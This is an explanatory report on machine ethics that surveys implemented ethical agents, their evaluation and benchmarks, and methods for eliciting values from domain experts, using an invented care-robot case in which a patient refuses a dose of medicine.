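# Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Agents: Eliciting Values, Deciding by Rules and Cases, and Explaining the Decision

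## What an ethical automated agent is and what it needs

Machine ethics is research that tries to build computer programs and robots able to take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. It concerns the conduct of the machine itself, while the older field of computer ethics deals mostly with what people do with their computers. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) makes this distinction. An ethical automated agent is a program or robot that uses represented values, rules or cases when it chooses, meaning that somebody has put the moral content into a form the machine can work on, such as a list of duties with numbers attached. Most of the well-known designs date from the 2000s and 2010s, before large language models began to answer moral questions.

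Engineers make a toaster safe by designing out the risk of fire. Allen and colleagues argued for building ethical agents because this approach gives too little protection once a system is complicated enough. Hundreds of engineers contribute to one machine, different companies supply the modules, and possibly no single person can foresee how the whole will respond to new inputs. If the designers cannot list the harmful situations beforehand, the machine needs some way to recognise possible harms and avoid them. Allen and colleagues gave an example from Colin Allen's drive from Texas to California. When he tried to buy fuel with a credit card he had not used on the trip, the card company's computer had flagged his account as suspicious, and he had to telephone a human agent to have the flag removed. The consequences were minor, but they could be much more serious if an automated medical system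 refused an operation.

### Built-in caution and ethical reasoning

The usual vocabulary for ethical agents comes from the philosopher James Moor, whose *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) restated a four-level scheme he had published the year before. The lowest level is ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Examples are a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the demand for enslaved boys as riders. The next level is implicit ethical agents, whose designers have built in ethical considerations, typically safety or security. Moor described these agents as designed reflexes. Examples are an aircraft's collision warning and a cash machine that checks the balance and caps the daily withdrawal.

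An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do in them, even when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics, while an implicit agent only acts according to ethics. Full ethical agents, the highest level, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human. Moor recommended that research aim for the explicit level because the full level was too ambitious and the implicit level too modest, though in 2007 he still called explicit ethical robots "futuristic". No level guarantees good behaviour. For example, a home computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam counts as an implicit unethical agent.

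Implicit and explicit agents can handle the same situation. The magazine Yale Scientific gives the example of a robot caregiver whose designers foresee that a patient may refuse medication and program the response in advance. That robot is an implicit agent. A robot that decided how to respond by weighing the patient's health against her wishes would be an explicit agent, even if it did the same thing. Moor allowed that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

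Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, objected that Moor's test for separating implicit from explicit ethical agents requires inspecting a machine's internal logic, which is often too opaque. They also denied that calculating with moral quantities is enough to make an agent explicit. On their view, a machine that is given a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and picks the action with the highest total is still implicit, much as a calculator that adds correctly is not reasoning morally. Their own test relies on outside observers and sets two conditions for an explicit agent. The observers must have a theory of which actions count as ethical that predicts the agent's behaviour better than any rival theory, and it must be impossible to guarantee that the agent will always choose one of those actions. A robotic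 floor cleaner that provably never pushes a toddler downstairs is therefore implicit, while one that generally avoids doing so, through reasoning that observers can model but not guarantee, is explicit.

Many of the systems that people call explicit would probably not meet this strict standard. In the same year, Slavkovik co-wrote a survey with Dennis, *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, that used the word more loosely. It counted as explicit any system that reasons about ethical concepts as part of its operation, including systems that do little more than compare scores. The looser usage is good enough for deciding how to build an agent, because what matters there is whether people can inspect and change the agent's values. Dennis and Slavkovik recommended implicit design wherever it is sufficient, since the makers can evaluate the moral choices during construction and give assurances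 about them. They recommended explicit design only for settings too unpredictable or too complex for that.

*The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) makes the more radical complaint that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. That may be right about the word, but it doesn't change the engineering problem. Moor's scheme remains a reference point. For example, Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators working under the European Union's AI Act.

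### The ethical theories in brief

Designers have mostly borrowed their ethical content from moral philosophy. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of systems by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), illustrates the main theories with a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man when teenagers harass him. Consequentialism judges an action by its results, so she acted well because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. Deontology judges an action by whether it fits rules or duties, and hers fitted the duty to help people in distress. Virtue ethics judges an action by the character it shows, here benevolence and courage. According to particularism, no general principle settles all such cases, rules are rough guides, and whether a feature of the situation counts for or against an action depends on the other features present.

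The most important theory for what follows is that of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) asked whether all right acts are right because of a single general characteristic. His theory was pluralist, holding that there are several basic duties and that none reduces to another. Dennis and Slavkovik list them as fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-injury, harm prevention, beneficence, self-improvement and justice. Ross called them prima facie duties, and Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, stresses that he contrasted them with absolute duties. A prima facie duty (from here on simply a duty) is a moral consideration that counts for or against an action and that other considerations can outweigh. For example, a promise to meet a friend is a reason to go, but an injured stranger on the way can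 be a stronger reason to stop.

Allen and colleagues matched absolute duties to hard constraints, which a program must never violate, and prima facie duties to soft constraints, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. This mapping does not specify which constraints to stretch or how far, and Ross denied that there is an algorithm for finding the most stringent duty in a given situation. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) reports his view that we can only contemplate the possible actions and think about the considerations in their favour.

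### A running case: the refused dose

An invented case illustrates the difficulty, and this report uses it throughout to compare methods. A care robot brings a patient a scheduled dose of medicine, and the patient refuses it. The robot can either notify a supervisor or accept the refusal. Three duties bear on the choice: preventing harm, providing benefit and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each option has a score for each duty, which is positive if the option satisfies the duty, negative if it violates the duty, and zero if it does neither.

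| | Harm prevention | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Notify minus accept | +1 | +1 | −2 |

Each of the first two rows is a duty profile, a device from the work of Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. If the robot accepts the refusal, it respects the patient's wish, but she comes to some harm and loses the medicine's benefit. If it notifies the supervisor, someone can still step in, but the robot has bypassed her decision. The bottom row subtracts one profile from the other. Notifying is one step better on harm prevention, one step better on benefit, and two steps worse on autonomy.

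Simple addition gives a tie, because each option totals −1. A designer could break the tie by giving harm prevention, benefit and autonomy the weights *h*, *b* and *a*. The robot then notifies if *h* + *b* is greater than 2*a* and accepts if it is smaller. Doubling the weight of harm prevention makes the robot notify (2 + 1 against 2), while doubling the weight of autonomy makes it accept (1 + 1 against 4). A designer could instead rank the duties and let the highest one decide, so the robot notifies if harm prevention ranks highest and accepts if autonomy does. Or the robot could count violations, in which case it notifies, because notifying violates one duty and accepting violates two. Each procedure takes only a few lines of code, but they disagree, and nothing in the table favours one over another.

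Adding the scores also assumes that a step of autonomy is the same size as a step of harm, which nobody has shown. A particularist would also ask what the scores leave out. If the patient is confused and takes the robot for an intruder, it is doubtful that accepting her refusal respects her autonomy at all. If it doesn't, the +1 is wrong regardless of how the scores are weighed.

### The parts of the agent

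To handle the refusal, an agent needs a source of values, a description of the situation, a decision procedure, a way to explain its decision, and a check on the whole system.

One source of an agent's values is the domain expert, someone with professional knowledge of the field where the agent will work. For the care robot that might be a nurse, who need not be an ethicist. Value elicitation means getting people to state or reveal their values in a form that a system can use. *Artificial Morality*, by Allen, Smit and Wallach, provides a widely used division of methods. A top-down design starts from a stated theory or from rules, such as a hospital's policy on refused medication. A bottom-up design starts from examples, perhaps a few hundred past refusals with a nurse's verdict on each, and a hybrid design uses both. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, top-down systems behave predictably,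 but people seldom state their moral knowledge in enough detail for a machine, and programmers can lose or distort some of it when they fill the gaps. They add that a bottom-up system may learn the wrong rule from its examples or fail on cases unlike them.

In an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Colin Allen described human moral agency as a hybrid in which duties, consequences and dispositions all matter and none is paramount. He said people reason before they act as far as time allows, then return to the question later in the hope of responding better next time. He added that hybrid machines this sophisticated were a long way off.

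The description of the situation gets less attention than it deserves. Before the robot can compare anything, something has to turn a patient's shake of the head into "accept: −1 on harm prevention", and that takes knowledge of the drug, the illness and how much time there is. Dennis and Slavkovik, who in 2018 named supplying this information as a key open problem, observe that work in machine ethics generally assumes it is available to the reasoning system, however complex and nuanced it is. Few researchers state the assumption openly.

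Once the agent has values and a description of the situation, it can decide in two main ways. A rule-based agent applies explicit general rules to the facts, such as "if missing the dose risks harm, notify". A case-based agent compares the situation with cases that someone has already judged, so the robot notifies because this refusal resembles one in which the nurse wanted to know. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between top-down and bottom-up approaches, which concerns where the moral content comes from. An agent can learn its moral content bottom-up and still decide by rules. GenEth, the Andersons' system, uses machine learning on ethicists' judgements to produce a principle, a general statement of when one action is ethically preferable to another, and then applies that principle as a rule. The literature does not use these labels quite consistently. Tolmeijer and colleagues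 list case-based reasoning among the top-down techniques, but they also say that case-based methods come closest to implementing particularism, the theory that relies least on general rules.

After the decision, people may want an explanation of what led the agent to it, or a justification of why it was right or at least permissible. Suppose the robot notifies the supervisor. One explanation is that its rule ranks harm prevention above autonomy, which can be true even if the rule is a bad one. The notification could be justified on the grounds that the missed dose was dangerous and the supervisor could still honour the refusal. That justification can be sound even if the robot sent the message because of a programming error.

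In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor proposed testing a robot's ethical competence empirically, either by comparing its decisions with human judgements or by asking it to justify those decisions. He preferred the second method because humans often disagree about ethics, which makes comparing verdicts less informative. A robot would show competence in an area if its justifications persuaded people as well as those of good human decision-makers. The weakness of the proposal is that a persuasive justification need not mention anything that actually happened inside the machine. Somebody who has to repair the robot or predict its next decision also needs a faithful explanation, one that identifies what produced the decision.

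The remaining part is the check, for which Dennis and Slavkovik favour formal verification in systems of this kind. A program works through every possible run of a model of the agent and tests whether the agent's choices always conform to a given code of ethics. The proof shows only that the agent follows the code given the information it has, which may be wrong. A verifier could establish that the care robot never accepts a refusal when the harm score is −1, but the patient would still be at risk if the robot had wrongly scored the harm as 0.

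Even a robot that passed every test of competence might not be the one that should decide. Moor made this distinction with the example of a robot that is perfectly able to choose someone's next meal. She would probably still want to choose for herself, and he thought she would be justified. The patient who refuses her dose could make a similar case for deciding herself.

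## What surveys of implemented systems have found

Research groups have built dozens of agents with some or all of these parts, and since 2018 a few surveys have tried to classify these agents and count their features. The surveys' results depend a good deal on which papers they included.

### Which systems the surveys include

Tolmeijer and colleagues made the most systematic search. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" combined with seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics" and "roboethics". Of about 700 results, 37 met their criteria. They then followed up related work and other publications by the same authors until they found nothing new, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines.

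Tolmeijer and colleagues included a paper only if it implemented a system, described one in enough detail for somebody else to implement it, or supplied a language for implementing ethical cases. Ethical behaviour had to be the main focus, and the system had to be explicitly sensitive to ethical variables in Moor's sense. This rules out a medication robot with a hard-coded safety routine, even if it treats patients well. They also left out purely theoretical papers, and where an author had described similar systems several times, they kept only the fullest account. Some of the 48 machines may be largely unimplemented, because a sufficiently detailed description was enough for inclusion.

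In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) covered more papers but aimed for a representative rather than exhaustive overview, and concentrated on agents acting alone. They submitted the survey in July 2024 and published it in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in March 2025, so it largely reflects the field as of mid-2024.

The other surveys are looser in how they selected papers. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, drew mainly on four AI conferences and some well-known journals. Their table has 20 publications, several of which are not about machines that make ethical decisions. Two, for example, study what people want a self-driving car to do when it must sacrifice either its passenger or pedestrians. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, discussed selected prominent implementations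 without a systematic search. Zhong and colleagues also name a 2020 survey of artificial moral agents by Cervantes and colleagues as one inspiration for their own.

These surveys draw on a small, overlapping set of systems. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, point out that the papers in the Tolmeijer, Nallur and Yu surveys overlap significantly, and the tables of Zhong and colleagues include many of the same systems. When two surveys agree, the second is therefore only weak confirmation of the first.

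### What the surveyors counted

Yu and colleagues sorted publications by purpose. Some explore ethical dilemmas, some give a single agent a way to decide, some help a group of agents decide together, and some address the ethics of systems that try to influence people. Nallur covered techniques first, then areas of application. Both arrangements help readers find relevant work, but neither gives the proportion of work in each category.

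Tolmeijer and colleagues, the main source for proportions, classified each system by its ethical theory, by non-technical choices such as whether it is top-down and how its makers evaluated it, and by its technology. About half the systems use a single type of ethical theory. The classification table lists 15 deontological systems, nine consequentialist ones, two particularist ones, and none based purely on virtue ethics. About a quarter of the proposals combine theories, and roughly half of these rank one theory above the other, usually putting duties above consequences. A little under 10% leave the choice of theory to the framework's user.

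The surveyors think this pattern arose because general rules are easier to encode than a procedure for particular cases nobody has seen yet, and because virtue ethics is about character, which gives a programmer little to implement. They were surprised to find so few systems that combined approaches, since Allen, Smit and Wallach had argued in 2005 that ethical machines would need to do so.

Most of the systems are top-down, and a little under a quarter combine top-down and bottom-up methods. Logical reasoning is the most common technology, and only about 10% of the papers rely on machine learning alone. Almost three in four systems are not meant for any particular domain. About half of the papers (51%) allow that different machines might follow different ethical views.

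Most of the systems lack features that a user would notice. Nearly 35% explain their output, about one in five has a user interface, and fewer than 17% let the user give feedback. Only 27% process their input automatically. For the rest, a person has to prepare the input by hand in some way, which in the refused-dose case could mean typing in the −1 for autonomy. This suggests that researchers have seldom tackled the problem of turning a real situation into a description an agent can use. About a quarter of the systems involve a robot, and some of those robots are simulated.

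For the 35% figure, Tolmeijer and colleagues recorded whether each system explains its output fully, partially or not at all, and marked several as partial. They did not grade the explanations, so a care robot that displayed "*h* + *b* is greater than 2*a*" after each decision could get the same credit as one that told the supervisor why the missed dose was dangerous. The figure also does not show whether the explanations were faithful or whether anybody understood them.

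Classifying the systems also took judgement. Two philosophers and a computer scientist assessed the ethical theories, and after several rounds of discussion they could not agree on four papers, which they labelled ambiguous. Tolmeijer and colleagues then sent a draft to 45 system authors. Of the 18 who replied, six agreed with the classification and 12 proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor. The surveyors changed six features across four papers. The small number of changes is fairly reassuring about the details, although 27 authors did not reply.

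Zhong and colleagues organized their survey around three stages: the source of the ethical guidance, the method of decision, and the evaluation. The source can be rules, an assessment of consequences, a conception of virtue, or examples from experts or the public. About 70% of the systems that use rules or consequences decide top-down, and about 80% of those that use datasets or examples decide bottom-up. Systems based on virtues are rare and are split equally between the two approaches.

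Much of this follows from the definitions of top-down and bottom-up, because a system's source largely determines which label its method gets. More interestingly, about 30% of the systems with rules or consequences as their source are not purely top-down. Their designers also used learning or past cases.

The definitions also differ between surveys. In 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues classified case-based reasoning as top-down, while in 2025 Zhong and colleagues classified it as bottom-up because it works from examples. If the care robot decided by finding the past refusal most like the present one and copying the nurse's verdict, it would be top-down under the first survey's definitions and bottom-up under the second's. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that many such assignments are open to interpretation.

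### Evaluation and the lack of shared benchmarks

Over half of the papers in the Tolmeijer survey have no evaluation or only an informal one, in which the authors walk through example scenarios or report that the results look reasonable. The remaining papers divide about equally between tests and formal proofs.

A test needs a standard to compare the system with, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found problems with each candidate. Public opinion can be badly wrong, as it was for centuries about slavery. Experts in ethics disagree with one another, sometimes on fundamental questions. The law doesn't cover most everyday morality, including most lying. By a count from their table, only about six systems were compared with expert judgement. One way to make that comparison is the Andersons' "ethical Turing test", which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes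 as comparing the machine's answers to dilemmas with an ethicist's. The machine passes if a significant number match. A proof doesn't require a panel of judges, but it does require a correct specification to have been written already.

Zhong and colleagues found that nearly half of the papers with top-down methods had no evaluation. Their standard was stricter than that of Tolmeijer and colleagues, because they did not count working through an example as evaluation. Tolmeijer and colleagues would count working out by hand what the care robot does about the refused dose as an informal evaluation.

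We can apply the stricter standard to the older survey by combining its "informal" and "none" categories. About half of the some 30 top-down entries in the Tolmeijer survey's table fall into those two categories. There is therefore no sign of improvement between the surveys, but the papers they cover overlap, so we shouldn't expect much difference. Zhong and colleagues suggest that many authors cannot evaluate their ideas because they have not implemented them far enough to run. Their survey is not quite consistent about how researchers evaluate the rest. They associate theory-based systems mainly with formal methods in one passage and mainly with experiments in another.

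Evaluations are more common for bottom-up systems, and most papers about them include one. Part of the reason must be convenience, since a researcher who has collected human judgements to train a system can hold some back to test it. But such a test measures agreement with the people who supplied the judgements, so if they were nurses who habitually overrode patients, a robot that did the same would score well.

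Even when researchers evaluate their systems, the results are hard to compare. A benchmark is a shared set of problems with agreed answers or an agreed scoring method. Tolmeijer and colleagues found none that could be used to verify whether an ethical machine was working as it should. There were no standard tasks, few datasets and no consensus on the correct output. Five years later, Zhong and colleagues still reported a lack of standard metrics and benchmarks across the field, and said the problems in different papers were often incomparable.

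Builders have mostly tested their systems on dilemmas, which Nallur calls "whetstones", instead of benchmarks. They declare an implementation a success if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. This is a weak test when the same people choose both the dilemma and the right answer, and it reveals little about how the system behaves in other situations. Nallur observed that even a typing error in the code could reverse the priorities of a robot that chose actions by numerical penalties for harm and disobedience, and he saw no substitute for careful and expensive experiments.

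Tolmeijer and colleagues cautioned against exaggerating the practical importance of the difficulty. Runaway trolleys are rare, and in many areas of life experts and the public largely agree on decent behaviour, so a machine confined to mundane settings might seldom encounter a contested case. This argument has some merit, but a refused dose is a mundane event on a hospital ward, and it still produced a tie between notifying and accepting.

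Their remedy was to build benchmarks one domain at a time, from typical cases whose answers the domain's experts agree on. Nallur also recommends working domain by domain, as do Zhong and colleagues. This is a change from 2018, when Yu and colleagues reported that AI researchers largely preferred general frameworks to ad hoc rules. The recommendation has had limited effect so far, since Zhong and colleagues found that most approaches were still not domain-specific.

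Other researchers often cannot check the published results because, as Tolmeijer and colleagues found, authors usually specified their idea but rarely supplied full implementation details or source code. Neither they nor Zhong and colleagues counted how many systems had gone into regular use, and a published prototype can be far from ready for such use. Nallur notes that the Andersons' early adviser for medical dilemmas was a proof of concept that nobody had tested with human users in its intended setting.

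### Reinforcement learning and language models

In the older surveys, people had written down the ethics for most of the systems. Much of the newer work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. Tolmeijer and colleagues had found only two such systems. Vishwanath and colleagues searched for work published before 4 January 2024 and got 605 results. They report keeping 62 papers in their introduction but 48 in their account of the method. The number of papers per year rose from 2020 and peaked in 2023.

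Most of this work is bottom-up and some is hybrid, so the top-down majority in the 2020 survey is a poor guide to what researchers have been building since. However, a search for the words "reinforcement learning" cannot measure that method's share of the whole field. Zhong and colleagues did not count explanations, interfaces or user feedback, so their survey has no newer figures to compare with the 35%, the one in five and the 17%.

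The figures on ethical theory do not carry over either. Vishwanath and colleagues report that most of the papers do not explicitly state their ethical basis, yet their table lists only five as unspecified. This is because they generally counted a paper as consequentialist if it did not mention rules or norms, on the grounds that reinforcement learning maximises a quantity anyway. An agent whose designers never thought about moral theory could therefore be counted as consequentialist. The largest category in the table, with 13 papers, is "human expert values", but only three papers have a human expert or demonstrator deciding what is ethical. Most of the papers do not explicitly say who decides.

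Benchmarks were also scarce. Few research teams shared a test setting, and they generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics instead of with a rival ethical design. Outperforming an agent without ethics shows only that the added ethics had some effect. The only family of tests that has seen much use involves sharing resources fairly among several agents. Others include a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is wrong. Vishwanath and colleagues found it hard to see anything specifically ethical in many of the simpler examples, where an agent must stay out of forbidden squares on a grid.

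There is no longer a shortage of benchmarks for language models. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) divides them into two broad groups. Some use scenarios based on moral theories, such as utilitarianism and deontology, to test a model from each perspective. Others draw on descriptions of what people actually value, crowdsourced judgements, or internet forums where users judge one another's conduct. A model could do well on one kind and badly on the other, so there is still no agreement on the correct output.

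Most of these benchmarks score a model's verdict. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes newer ones that score the reasoning instead. One of them, MoReBench, has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by experts. Its makers reported that the usual scaling laws, which predict how models improve as they grow, did not predict moral reasoning ability, and that models favoured particular ethical frameworks. The criteria apply to the reasoning a model displays, which may not faithfully explain its answer.

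A written dilemma also describes the situation for the model, while a care robot would have to recognize that the patient is refusing and then act. Some researchers are developing tests for agents that make a series of decisions, such as the benchmark in *MoralityGym* (2026).

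## Asking domain experts for values and rules

The most direct way to get values for an ethical agent, or for a test of one, is to ask people who know the setting. For the care robot, designers could ask nurses what matters when a patient refuses a dose and what they would want the robot to do. Designers can also estimate people's values statistically from how they judge cases, but people who answer in words can give reasons and correct misunderstandings.

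In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. In a focus group, several people hold a discussion and respond to one another, and in a workshop they also produce something, such as a draft set of rules. Researchers can also start from an existing list of values and ask experts which apply. A well-known list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose revised theory has 19 values, including self-direction, power and tradition.

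In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) combined several of these methods to list concerns and values for social robots. They screened 734 records of research on robots in healthcare, education and homes, kept 43 publications, and grouped the concerns in them under values such as privacy, equality and truth. Two focus groups of experts in the philosophy and ethics of technology then reviewed the list. The researchers built the resulting list into a web tool for robot designers, the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass, and tested it in a pilot study.

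Such a list can remind designers of problems they might overlook, for example that a robot's cameras also record bystanders or that a user may become emotionally dependent on the machine. It also has the same gaps as the literature it draws on. All 43 publications came from researchers working in North America or Western Europe.

### Finding the values relevant to a context

A general list of values doesn't tell a designer which ones matter in a particular setting, or what they mean there. When people share information on social media, for instance, privacy matters and means control over how others collect and use that information, while physical health probably doesn't matter much. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for identifying and defining the values that matter in a given setting. Most people find it hard to think about values in the abstract, so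 participants read real opinions and name the value behind each one.

The opinions came from two surveys in which Dutch residents chose between policy options and could explain their choices. One survey produced 59,461 usable opinions on lifting Covid-19 restrictions in spring 2020, and the other produced 3,221 on a municipality's energy policy. A respondent who wanted nursing homes to readmit visitors wrote that loneliness and isolation were a bigger killer than the virus. A reader might record the value "mental health" for this opinion, with keywords such as "loneliness" and "stress".

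In the first phase, exploration, each reader works alone. Nobody can read all 59,461 opinions, so software chooses which ones to show. A language model converts every opinion, and every value the reader has recorded, into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each unread opinion, the software measures the distance to the nearest item among the opinions the group has already seen and the values this reader has recorded. It then shows the opinion with the greatest distance, because that one is least like anything so far. The reader adds a value, revises an old one or moves on, and stops when new opinions no longer change their list of values.

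In the second phase, consolidation, a small group combines its members' lists. The software presents the most similar pair of values first. The people who recorded them explain what they meant, and the group merges the two, rewords them or leaves them unchanged. Finally, the group writes a goal for each value, stating what someone who holds that value wants. For mental health, the goal was to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being.

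Liscio's team tried the method with six researchers in two groups of three. Exploration took each person a little over an hour per topic, and consolidation took each group 105 to 120 minutes. The groups produced 11 and 9 values for Covid-19 and 14 and 13 for energy.

Two raters then judged how useful each value would be to a policymaker in each context, and rated values much higher for the context they came from. Liscio and colleagues call these raters policy experts, but they were graduate students with a background in technology and policy. They discussed their disagreements before giving their final ratings. The 52 online workers who passed the attention checks found the values clear, rating them 4.4 out of 5 on average for Covid-19 and 4.1 for energy. They had more trouble telling values apart, with about 14% of the Covid-19 pairs and 23% of the energy pairs scoring below the midpoint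 of the scale.

The two groups' lists were less alike than the claim of consistency suggests. Workers labelled 100 opinions per topic with values from one list or the other. The similarity of two values was the number of opinions that got both labels, divided by the number that got at least one. The researchers called the lists consistent because every value had a similarity above zero with some value in the other list, but one opinion labelled with both values is enough for that. Some pairs were obviously close, such as "economic prosperity" and "economic security", but others, such as "planning for rainy days" and "technical reliability", took some interpretation to connect.

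In a follow-up, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) reported that values from Axies were more specific to their context than general values and better suited to labelling opinions. The 2021 trial had no comparison group working without the software, so it can't show how much the choice of opinions helped.

For the care robot, patients and nurses could write down their views on refused medication. Someone reading these views might find a value missing from the table of three duties, perhaps dignity, but would still have no weights and no rule. The values people hold may also differ from those a robot ought to promote. For example, one group's Covid-19 list included "conformity" and "acceptance of misbehavior".

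### Turning "respect autonomy" into a rule

Agreeing that the robot should respect autonomy doesn't tell a programmer what it should do when the patient refuses a dose. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a five-stage process for turning such a principle into a rule with exceptions. The results are called SLEEC rules because the process covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. The paper presents the process as a proof of concept, using the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. We can apply the same stages to the refused dose.

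**Stage 1** is to collect the principles that bear on the robot's work. Townsend and colleagues start from Ross's duties and add principles from law, professional codes, culture and other sources. Autonomy, for example, comes from medical ethics and is not a separate duty on Ross's list. For the refused dose, the principles are autonomy, harm prevention and benefit.

In **Stage 2**, the group finds a proxy for each principle that is concrete enough to act on, and matches it with what the robot can do. Consent, for example, is a proxy for autonomy. If the care robot can recognise a spoken refusal, the group can write a preliminary rule that the robot accepts a patient's refusal of a dose. A rule about confused patients would be useless if the robot could not detect confusion, but the need for such a rule could be a reason to add that ability.

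**Stage 3** is to look for concerns, which are ways that following the rule might violate a norm. The dressing robot had a preliminary rule to open the curtains when the user asked. This respected the user's autonomy but could let people on the street see the user half-dressed. With the refused dose, the obvious concern is that the patient may be harmed without it.

**Stage 4** is to identify conflicts, where the robot ought to do two things but cannot do both, and to resolve them if possible. Townsend's team give the example of a user who refuses medicine, where autonomy conflicts with harm prevention. The participants judge which principle matters more in this context, without a prior ranking or a sum of scores. The researchers hold that such a judgement can be reasonable even if the values share no common scale. The drawback is that people have to break the tie in the refused-dose table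 themselves.

**Stage 5** is to write the group's decision into the rule as an exception, which the researchers call a defeater. Suppose the group decides that the robot should accept a refusal unless missing the dose would harm the patient, in which case it should notify the supervisor. In the running case, accepting scores −1 on harm prevention, so the robot notifies the supervisor. If the group had reserved the exception for serious harm, say −2, the robot would accept the refusal.

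The revised rule then goes back to stage 3, because an exception can raise concerns of its own. Someone may point out that the patient might be confused and take the robot for an intruder. A risk of harm is a reason against accepting the refusal, but the refusal still counts for something. Confusion undercuts the refusal itself, so that it may no longer be a reason to accept at all. To reason with such exceptions, the robot needs a non-monotonic logic, which, unlike ordinary deductive logic, allows new information to cancel an earlier conclusion.

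The process ends when nobody raises another concern, though the group may still have missed some. Townsend's team accept this. A rule that listed every circumstance would be too long to use or learn, and they quote the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone can even formulate one. Software can check the written rules for contradictions, but it cannot supply an exception that nobody has thought of. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (2025), Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman turned to settling conflicts between norms through interaction between people and the agent. The care robot, for instance, might first ask the patient why she is refusing.

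### What experts know but do not say

Before undressing somebody, a human carer closes the curtains, asks permission and checks that the room is warm. Townsend's team describe these steps as implied in the job of caring. A carer who was asked for the rules of dressing a patient might well leave them out because they seem too obvious to mention. This is tacit knowledge, which people can act on without being able to state fully.

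Some evidence of this comes from a Delft University of Technology thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026). Landuyt joined a Dutch robotics company and worked on how a mobile robot should move through hospital and care home corridors. The abstract reports semi-structured interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers, but according to the main text, Landuyt interviewed four engineers this way and learned the care staff's views by observing a partner's interviews and asking informal questions while the robot was in use. The evidence about care staff is therefore thinner than the abstract suggests.

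One nurse told the researchers that she sees the patient herself and that this isn't possible with a robot. Landuyt took her to mean that nurses read a patient's body and other non-verbal cues. That interpretation is plausible, but a programmer would still need to know which cues and what they mean. The engineers had tacit knowledge too. One said the team did such things "a bit subconsciously", and another said a patient's experience was hard to account for during development because nobody could measure it.

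The usual remedy is to give people something concrete to react to. Axies uses opinions, Townsend's team use draft rules, and GenEth, discussed later, puts cases to ethicists. Landuyt showed 20 people videos of a simulated robot driving with two different planners. With the standard planner, the robot kept to its path and stopped when somebody blocked it, while with the experimental planner it steered aside early to signal where it was going.

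In the earlier interviews, participants had talked mostly about justice and patient autonomy. When they saw the robot in an emergency, they overwhelmingly preferred the experimental planner because it avoided delays. Landuyt concluded that interviews alone risk recording an idealised picture of care. Participants may also have valued autonomy but wanted an exception for emergencies that they hadn't thought to mention. On either explanation, a designer who relied on the interviews would have chosen the wrong behaviour for emergencies.

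### One word with several meanings

The care staff and the engineers in the Delft project often meant different things by the same word. For the engineers, attentiveness meant that a sensor detected the patient leaving the bed and sent an alarm. A care worker described it as a feeling that the robot was moving along with you and inviting you. Reciprocity was a relationship of mutual adaptation for the care staff, but for the engineers it meant an acknowledgement, such as a light that comes on after somebody presses a button. If both groups agreed that the care robot must "respond to a refusal", the engineers might program a confirming beep while the nurses expected the robot to find out what was wrong.

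Specialists in ethics don't use the words in the same way either. In the refused-dose table, autonomy means respecting the patient's decision. The initial list that Abbo and colleagues drew from the literature puts not forcing the user under "empowerment". It uses "autonomy" for independence from other people and the risk of becoming dependent on the robot. A designer who looked up only "autonomy" in that list would miss the point about not forcing the user, which matters most for the refused dose.

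Landuyt's remedy was a value hierarchy, a diagram that breaks a value down into norms and then into technical requirements. For example, the value of responsiveness leads to the norm that people should be able to read the robot's intentions from its movements. That norm leads to the requirement for a planner that takes these movement signals into account when it chooses a path. Care staff can check the values in the diagram while engineers work from the requirements.

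Even so, making a value more concrete loses some of its meaning. For example, a patient could easily read the intentions of a robot that drove past and ignored her, but no nurse would call it responsive.

Translating experts' values into code can lose more of their meaning. For the experimental planner, Landuyt reused software from earlier work that gave each goal a fixed weight. Keeping consistently to one side when passing a person had a weight of 11, and progress towards the destination had a weight of 2. Landuyt interprets this as valuing politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency, which is right only if the two quantities are on the same scale. The weights still affect how the robot treats people, and a nurse who reviewed the value hierarchy would not have seen them. Landuyt suggests giving care staff a slider to adjust such weights themselves.

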